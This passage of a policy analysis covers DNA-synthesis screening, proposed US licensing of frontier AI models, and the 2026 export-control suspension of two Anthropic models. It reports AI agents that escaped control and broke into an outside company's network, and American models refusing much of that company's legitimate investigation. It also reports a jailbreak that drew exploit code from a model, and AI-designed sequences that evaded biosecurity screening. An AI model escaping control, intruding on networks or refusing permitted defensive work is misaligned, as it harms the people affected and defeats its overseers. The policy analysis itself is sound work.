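Rules for buyers can still reach suppliers abroad. American customers make 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), and foreign firms must meet the American standard if they want to sell to federally funded customers. IFP reports that one German supplier adopted a better screening tool for this reason. Sellers that don't screen orders usually have an advantage over those that do, but under these rules they lose federally funded customers. The rules don't affect suppliers that are content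 to sell to others.

Britain relies on the *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, which the science ministry (DSIT) published in October 2024. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes the guidance's recommendations for suppliers, which include checking identity for every order and updating customer information every 18 months. Compliance is voluntary, although the government has named compulsory screening as a priority.

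The EU's proposed Biotech Act would go further than the American policy by covering everyone who sells or makes synthetic DNA in the Union, whoever pays for the research. Mehta and Hopkins report that it would allow fines of up to 5% of a firm's worldwide annual revenue, but they don't expect the EU to adopt it until 2027. China has no national rule, though BGI and some other large Chinese suppliers belong to the consortium.

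### DNA printers and AI-designed sequences

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, so no supplier sees what is made. Controls therefore have to apply when the machine is sold or be built into it. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* argues that cryptography can allow central screening even of offline machines.

The American policy requires new machines bought with federal funds to refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. It doesn't cover machines already in laboratories. According to Wang, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back these older machines but don't have to. Few machines are in use so far, so controls built in now would cover most future ones. Yet Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*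 that they know of nobody who works full-time on the problem.

AI poses a different problem for screening because it can design sequences that look unlike anything in the database. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI protein-design tools to produce tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, entirely on computers, and ran them through four screening programs. Many passed. Before publishing, the researchers confidentially told the software makers, who issued patches. The patched programs caught on average 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work like the originals.

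A sequence that passes screening is dangerous only if the protein it encodes still works. IFP notes that when researchers made a few harmless proteins altered in a similar way, the proteins did not reliably keep their function. The tools used to alter them dated from about 2023, though, and better ones may close this gap. Zakaria and colleagues report that the patched screening programs vary in how well they recognise AI-altered sequences when given only fragments. Several companies are developing software that predicts what a sequence does instead of matching it to a known threat.

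Monrad and colleagues, who have promoted screening of DNA orders for years, now say that checking only gene-length orders is not enough. They cite new ways to assemble DNA from short pieces and the growing abilities of AI agents. They also accept that screening as a whole might one day be less robust than they had hoped. Their organisation has begun work on other points of control, such as contract laboratories and stocks of live pathogens.

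### The three systems compared

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Listed ingredients and equipment, many with ordinary uses | Synthetic DNA and samples of listed pathogens |
| Number of suppliers | About a dozen countries by the mid-1970s | Thousands of plants | About 200 makers of gene-length DNA, and over 700 DNA suppliers in all |
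| Means of detection | Material accounts, inspections and emissions | Declarations, inspections and chemical traces | Checks on orders and customers, with no international inspectors |
| Main failure | Secret sales and home-built centrifuges | Front companies, undeclared stocks and unlisted chemicals | Suppliers that check badly or not at all |

A government can't watch each of many suppliers as closely as the IAEA watches a reprocessing plant. Cheap checks therefore matter more, because small firms can afford them and honest customers hardly notice them. It also matters more that the rule covers most of the market, because this removes the advantage of skipping the check. With both in place, screening can work tolerably well across hundreds of suppliers, though one careless supplier can still let a patient attacker through.

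A careless DNA supplier has to fill another dangerous order to help each new attacker, and the authorities can shut it down before it does. A published weight file is more like a live culture, because anyone who has it can make more and pass it on.

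## How a licence to train or release a model would work

Under a release licence, the government decides before a model is published, when a refusal can still stop the weights from spreading. Governments already require approval for some products that could kill people who have no way to judge the risk. In the United States, nobody may sell a new medicine or carry passengers in a new type of airliner until a federal agency has approved it. Approval regulation keeps a product off the market until its maker has shown that it is acceptable, whereas under most product law the authorities must show that a product is dangerous before they can stop its sale.

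### Medicines and aircraft

A drug maker needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new drug on people and again before it sells the drug. To begin trials, it files the results of laboratory and animal tests and a plan for the trials. These usually start with a few dozen volunteers and grow to hundreds or thousands of patients, and the FDA can halt them at any time. When the maker applies to sell the drug, the FDA weighs its benefits against its risks. The agency can approve the drug only for some uses, demand further studies, and withdraw the approval later.

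The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets a ceiling on risk instead. A failure that would destroy an airliner must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test-fly an airliner for that long, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

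In *Certified Safe*, Salvador borrowed from both agencies. A developer would need one approval to begin a very large training run and another to deploy the finished model, and the regulator would monitor the model after release. Anderljung and colleagues were less committed to licences. They wanted safety standards, registration and reporting requirements that would show the government what developers are doing, and some way to make developers comply. Their options for securing compliance included voluntary certification, fines and, as the strictest, licences.

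The FDA's method suits AI better than the FAA's, because a neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates to multiply. A regulator has to test the whole model and hope that the tests resemble real use. But a drug stays the same molecule after approval, while a developer may update a model every month and users may connect it to new tools. People also write jailbreaks to make models fail, a problem that drug regulators don't face with patients.

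### From application to withdrawal

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, would not require a licence to train or release a model, but it is detailed enough to show what most steps of a licensing regime would require.

Any licensing regime needs a rule for when a developer must apply. Anderljung and colleagues suggested basing it on training compute because a developer knows that figure before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) also uses compute. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a frontier developer as anyone who has begun training one. Two higher tiers depend on revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and spending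 of at least $1 billion. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion.

Under the bill, a large developer must register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and pay a fee before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model. Registration is weaker than a licence because the developer only has to state who it is, where it works and who owns it, and the Under Secretary has no power to turn it down because its model is dangerous. The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, a small sum for a company that has spent $1 billion.

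The applicant then files evidence. Under the July bill, every frontier developer publishes a report when it releases a model, on the model's intended uses, restrictions and any assessment of catastrophic risk. Large developers also publish a safety framework with their risk thresholds and security measures, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow it. About every three months, they send the government a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but must give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

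The developer knows the model best and could check this evidence itself, but it wants to release the model. A government agency is more independent but may lack people who can do the work. The July bill gives this job to private companies called independent verification organisations, which need a government licence. To get one, a verifier submits its testing methods and shows that it is independent of the AI industry. It loses the licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Each very large developer must hire a verifier and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot edit the findings first.

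The verifier also needs a standard, which in the July bill is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits but might help someone kill a million people, and the verifier values each life at $10 million. The model passes if the chance of those deaths is 1 in 1,000, because the expected harm is then $10 billion. It fails at 1 in 300, when the expected harm is $33 billion. No existing test can distinguish between those two probabilities. A ceiling on risk like the FAA's would require the same estimate, but it would at least prevent high profits from justifying a larger risk.

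Approval can come with conditions. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the assessed risk to determine how a model may be released, so a regulator might allow access through an API with certain safeguards but forbid publishing the weights. Later changes to a model's release or use may need a new decision from the regulator. Under the July bill, publishing the weights of an existing model, or letting customers fine-tune it, is a substantial modification if the change calls for a new risk assessment.

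The last step is withdrawal. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, provisionally for up to 45 days and then for up to 90 days at a time. Each renewal requires a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and the developer can then go to court. Breaking an order costs up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully is a crime. These powers would work well against a model behind an API, which the developer can switch off, but hardly at all against published weights.

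### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed instead to regulate the few large companies at the frontier as organisations. They would use measures such as annual spending on AI research and development to decide which companies to cover. Bank supervisors similarly examine how a bank manages risk overall instead of approving each loan.

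One argument for this approach is that much of the danger lies outside any single finished model. A company can be careless with its weights, let an untested model run its own research, or combine several modest models into a capable system. A rule that applies only once a model is released misses all of these. Training compute is also becoming a poorer guide to ability, because developers get more out of a model by giving it more computing time for each task. Developers would find it harder to stay under a spending limit by redesigning a training run, and accountants already know how to measure spending. Start-ups would be exempt from the rules until they grew.

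A regulator that supervises a company continuously is also better placed to notice danger before there is a product to approve. However, a company's size is a poor guide to whether a particular model is dangerous. Spending identifies the developers likely to reach a new capability first, so it is a suitable test if the rules are meant to cover only them. Rules meant to cover every developer that reaches a particular capability must also include those that get there later, which spend much less.

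The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. Whether a company has any duties depends on its model's compute, and how many it has depends on the company's finances. The Act's sponsors present its focus on large companies as an advantage. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said it covers only a "handful of companies", as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

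### Four American proposals

OpenAI openly supported licences for powerful models early in the debate, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Support then moved to a lighter approach in which companies write and publish their own safety frameworks, but the idea of licensing persisted in Congress. A 2025 Senate bill would have barred developers from deploying an advanced system unless they complied with a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

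The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026. The draft relied on private audits and gave no agency a veto over a model, as IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* explained. It also overrode many state laws. The Institute for Law & AI opposed passing it in that form, but thought a similar bill with stronger federal powers and less interference with the states would be an excellent first step. The July bill moved in that direction by adding the emergency orders and limiting its override of state law to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* contrasts this narrower override with the draft's blanket rule on AI development.

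Trahan has since revised the bill again. The main change, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), is that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte, a Republican who led the July version, is not formally a sponsor of the new one, though Trahan says they are still talking. The revised bill keeps the outside verifiers and the power to block a dangerous model. Like the July version, it sets no binding federal safety standards.

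Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It is a full licensing bill because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that the law should require independent monitors inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act would in effect put into law the approval system the White House already runs informally.

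Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three congressional proposals with a formal sponsor from each party. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require human oversight of the company's research. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three proposals. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

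Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The July FRONTIER bill uses similar figures for deaths and damage, but differs more in who decides.

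Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and the court would give no deference to the department or to the outside evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available (reported in Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim considers the draft better than FRONTIER on company security and on AI that automates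 AI research.

| Proposal | Who tests | How the government stops a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | It withholds the approval needed for release | Remain |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary blocks it | Remain |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | The Commerce Department blocks it | Remain |
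| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | The Commerce Department persuades a court | Many overridden |

A court is slower than an official, but it protects a company from a government that uses safety as a pretext. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious executive branch, so its fear of this is understandable. The July FRONTIER bill instead addresses this fear by letting the Secretary act first and making the order expire unless he can justify it again. That seems better for a danger that could spread in days, because a model escaping during a hearing, which no court could recall, is a greater harm than a wrongly blocked developer losing some weeks of sales.

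None of these proposals is law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Senate negotiators were then working on another draft, which would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any that do not pass by early January.

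Most requirements would also take effect long after a bill passed. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, although the Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. The July FRONTIER bill allows 180 days to write the rules on verifiers, and very large developers would have a year after the first verifier is licensed to hire one. If the cost of a capability keeps falling 3.9-fold a year, a capability that costs $40 million when a bill passes will cost about $5 million 18 months later.

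### A $5 million model

A hypothetical company with twenty employees and $2 million in revenue spends $5 million to train a model that matches a dangerous frontier model from the year before, and plans to publish the weights. The earlier model cost $100 million to train. On average, training costs don't fall that much in a year, so the company has also used distillation and copied published methods.

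The July FRONTIER bill does not cover this company. DeepSeek's $5.6 million final training run for V3 in 2024 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Computing power per dollar has roughly doubled since then, so $5 million would now buy about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a seventeenth of the bill's threshold. Whatever the model could do, the company would not have to file a report, and the Secretary could not use the emergency power against it, because that power applies only to frontier models.

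The company might be covered if it built on someone else's model. The July bill counts the compute of the original training run as well as any later fine-tuning, so fine-tuning an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP could make the company a frontier developer. Adding $5 million of further training to an open-weight model like DeepSeek-V3 would leave the total far below that threshold. If the company did cross it, it would have to publish a report when it released the model and tell the government of any serious incident within 72 hours, and the Secretary could issue an emergency order against it. Its size would still exempt it from the safety framework, the annual audit, registration and the verifier. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the June draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, which would have exempted the company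 altogether.

The July bill also prevents officials from correcting this, because the Under Secretary can raise the compute threshold but cannot lower it. Officials must take account of better algorithms and hardware when setting the threshold, and those improvements would be a reason to lower it if the aim is to cover dangerous models. Congress would have to pass another law to allow that. If the revised bill keeps the July thresholds, it has the same gap.

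Under the MONITOR Act, the company would need approval if the law defined an advanced model by what it can do, but not if the definition depended on compute or on being near the frontier. Schiff's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the target as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". The company's model is as dangerous as last year's best but no longer among the most advanced, so "most dangerous" suggests that the Act would cover it, while "most advanced" suggests that it would not.

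Evaluators placed inside a company under the SAFE AI Act could catch a dangerous model before release, but a small company might not have one. The Act's sponsors speak of frontier models and the most powerful systems, and placing officials inside every twenty-person company would be impractical. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Even if that rule applied to small companies, one with $2 million in revenue could not pay for a billion dollars of damage.

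Anthropic's draft is meant for frontier models, and its definition of harm follows California's AI law. If the draft also follows California's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the company is exempt. If not, the department would still have to learn about the model, prepare a case and win in court before the company posted a file.

A rule based on what a model can do could cover this company. Anyone planning to publish a model above some modest level of general ability would first have to run a standard set of dangerous-capability tests. Cybersecurity tests need not cost much. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so three hundred runs would cost about $14,000, or 0.3% of the company's training budget. Biology is harder to test because the tests measure stand-ins for the real work. The company would also have to report the model, since nobody else may know that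 it exists.

### Enforcement, capture and the limits of testing

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that licensing fails because people who mean harm will not apply, and as costs fall, the authorities will be less able to find them. A licence would then mainly burden developers who would have behaved responsibly anyway.

One reply is that a developer can cause a disaster without malice, and most capable models come from ordinary companies with offices, investors and customers, which usually obey the law even when they dislike it. Another is that a legal duty gives the police grounds to act, which Japan's police lacked when Aum Shinrikyo was making sarin. These replies are convincing for frontier models, which still take a great deal of money and equipment to train. They are much weaker for a capability that costs $5 million, and when it costs $50,000, a licence requirement will probably do little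 more than give prosecutors an additional charge.

Licensing may also protect the companies that already dominate. A compliance cost of $2 million a year would be 40% of the small company's training budget, but only 0.06% of annual spending for a developer that spends $10 billion over three years. Large companies can also afford to help write the rules. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic's draft suggests the company is more afraid of rules being enforced against it than of a government being unable to enforce rules against everyone.

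Legislators usually answer this objection by exempting small companies, which is why the July FRONTIER bill has tiers. But an exemption that protects start-ups from unfair costs also covers the $5 million model. That is acceptable for a frontier target, because small companies seldom reach the frontier first. For a fixed-capability target, a better answer is a duty that small companies can afford, with the government paying for the tests if necessary.

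Capture can also happen through the evaluators. Anthropic's draft lets them certify themselves and lets the companies pay them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that they will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The July FRONTIER bill requires licences for its verifiers and an annual report to Congress on their independence, but developers would still choose and pay them. Aviation shows how this can go wrong. The FAA had delegated much of its checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a House committee later found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators are under less pressure to please developers, but they may still hope to work for them one day.

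Another objection is that no test can prove a model safe. If a tester makes n independent attempts to get dangerous help and all of them fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 failed attempts. Those attempts cover only the kinds of attack the tester thought of, and someone may find a better jailbreak soon after approval. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* concedes that nobody can yet say when a system has been tested enough. It argues for licensing private verifiers for that reason, since a guaranteed market would draw money and talent into building the missing tests.

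Drug trials do not prove safety either, and the FDA withdraws some medicines after rare side effects appear. Approval still keeps many bad drugs off the market, and an AI regulator could likewise refuse to license models that fail known tests. The danger is that officials, customers and the developer may treat a licence as a guarantee of safety.

An agency also needs enough people and money to run the process. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few staff, models could therefore be released before their evaluations were finished. Removing the deadline would prevent this but would let a slow agency hold up useful models indefinitely.

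Under the June draft, CAISI would get $100 million a year. If it spent all of that on the 14 to 16 near-frontier models a year that Kumar and Manning forecast, it would have at most about $7 million for each. If a fixed-capability rule covered a hundred models a year, it would have $1 million for each. Application fees could help, as they do at the FDA. Pay is also a problem, because the people who can test these models can earn far more by building them.

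A licence would be hardest to enforce against foreign developers. The July FRONTIER bill covers any developer operating in American interstate or foreign commerce, which would include a Chinese company selling API access to American customers. The government could fine that company or cut it off from the American market, much as the new rules on synthetic DNA put pressure on foreign suppliers. Those penalties would matter much less to a company that gives its weights away and has no American assets.

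An American licence could not have stopped Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing their weights. It could still have governed the American models that came first, and kept American companies from giving the developers that followed their weights or unlimited access for distillation. To restrict Chinese releases as well, the United States would need China to adopt a similar rule, and each government would need a way to check that the other was enforcing it.

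## What governments have restricted so far

The United States has no licensing law for AI models, but in June 2026 its government used an export law to force two models off the market for 18 days. It then persuaded a second company to delay a release. The European Union and China have gone further in writing rules, though neither wrote them mainly to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

### Eighteen days in June

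On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary process for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer works with officials to choose those partners. The test doesn't cover biology, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but had modest cyber abilities would not qualify.

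The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but this disclaimer applies only to the section that creates the voluntary process. Agencies can still use the powers they already have under other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted defenders in Project Glasswing. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company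 had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer. Lutnick threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

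The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to older models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

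Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first. That sequence makes sense if the concern is who has access, because officials can check a short list of infrastructure companies but not the whole public. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

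*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but refused harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

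Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else. Further talks followed, and Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) describes a "collaborative back and forth" between the chief executive and two cabinet secretaries. The government then approved a general release on 9 July.

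The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and the GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13. Both were much shorter than the four to seven months by which open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber ability. Two weeks is long enough to train a better filter, as Anthropic did, but far too short for hospitals and power companies to repair their systems.

### Treating access as an export

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, an unpublished notice to a company that it needs an export licence for something it could previously supply without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letters often come before broader public rules.

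Is-informed letters are also quick to issue because the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications, don't have to approve them. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place in Anthropic's case.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

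Neither ground had previously supported an order like this one. An export normally means that software or technical knowledge reaches a foreign person, even inside an American office, but an API user receives only the model's answers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

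The department also treated the model itself as the controlled item, whereas an earlier rule from January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered only model weights. The department used a regulation about particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner, so that a Canadian lawyer, for example, needed one because of what a Chinese intelligence officer might do.

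Some policy arguments support the government's reading, but they are reasons to give BIS the power and don't settle whether it already had it. If a model can write a working exploit, its answers may contain what export controls are meant to keep from an adversary, whether or not the weights have moved. An intelligence service could also open an account through a company in a friendly country, which is a reason not to limit the order to China and Russia.

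In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the public notice and interagency steps that the 2018 Act requires before it can control an emerging technology. They also asked whether models that remained on sale had the same ability.

Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge to cancel the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge ruled on whether API access is an export, so BIS can still make that claim about another model.

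### The August framework and the September accord

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline at the start of August. They went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended the briefings.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. While the government reviews a model, the developer keeps it in a high-security environment, logs who uses it and limits access by its own employees. These are among the few controls anywhere on a company's internal use of an unreleased model. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Reviewers can therefore test the safeguards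 that customers will encounter, but the review comes too late to influence training.

The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly leaves them unrestricted after release. It therefore misses the Chinese releases that worry Washington most (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Moonshot was very unlikely to volunteer a model for American inspection anyway, so the exclusion probably matters more for American companies that publish weights. Some of them welcome having fewer obstacles, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

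In September, a coalition asked the White House to release its AI framework, arguing that Congress needed to see it to write its own rules (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a second voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that they promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight, and that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating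 ambition*.

The accord gained deadlines in December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the six companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before those standards exist. The accord covers how a company manages itself, so it doesn't assign anyone to decide whether a particular model may be sold.

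### Security measure or secret licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing without a law. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets early access and when it can be released to the public. Adam Conner, who wrote the article, thinks the June order against Anthropic made later requests hard to refuse, and notes that OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

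Kessler's testimony supports this reading. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward if the process was voluntary, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's path. No company is known to have refused, so nobody can be sure what would happen if one did, but a developer that had seen Anthropic lose its best product overnight had good reason to agree.

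Conner mainly fears abuse. Because the rules and the list of trusted partners are secret, a president could give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or hold back a company that competes with one his family had invested in. These examples are hypothetical, but the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Defense Department's decision to label the company a "supply chain risk", and it did not explain publicly why it had acted against Anthropic alone. Some on the right also object. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

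Five Democratic senators wrote in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) that customers who can't predict whether an American model will stay available may turn to Chinese ones. They noted that the share price of a Chinese AI company on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the June order, though this reflects what investors expected, and customers may have acted differently. The senators also gave a more direct example. When OpenAI's escaped agents broke into an outside company's network, the company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused much of the work.

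The government bases its case on what the models can do. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use them, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Kessler denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order. He told the committee that the government had assessed the risk itself, and that such assessments were CAISI's job.

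That fear was reasonable for Mythos 5, which could find and exploit flaws better than almost any human expert. It is a weaker reason for switching off Fable 5 if the Amazon technique only unlocked what older models would do anyway. The government may have had evidence it could not publish. But CAISI's researchers later tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency on 12 June. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to the lack of any public standard or review.

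Anthropic complied but disputed the decision. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible today, so recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly every new release if the same standard were applied evenly. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

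Regulators have reason to keep the questions in a cyber test secret, because publishing them would help developers tune their models to pass and might show attackers what to look for. This doesn't justify hiding the definition of a covered model, the list of officials who decide, or the way to appeal. The Food and Drug Administration publishes its procedures while protecting companies' trade secrets, and an AI regulator could do the same.

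### The European Union's powers

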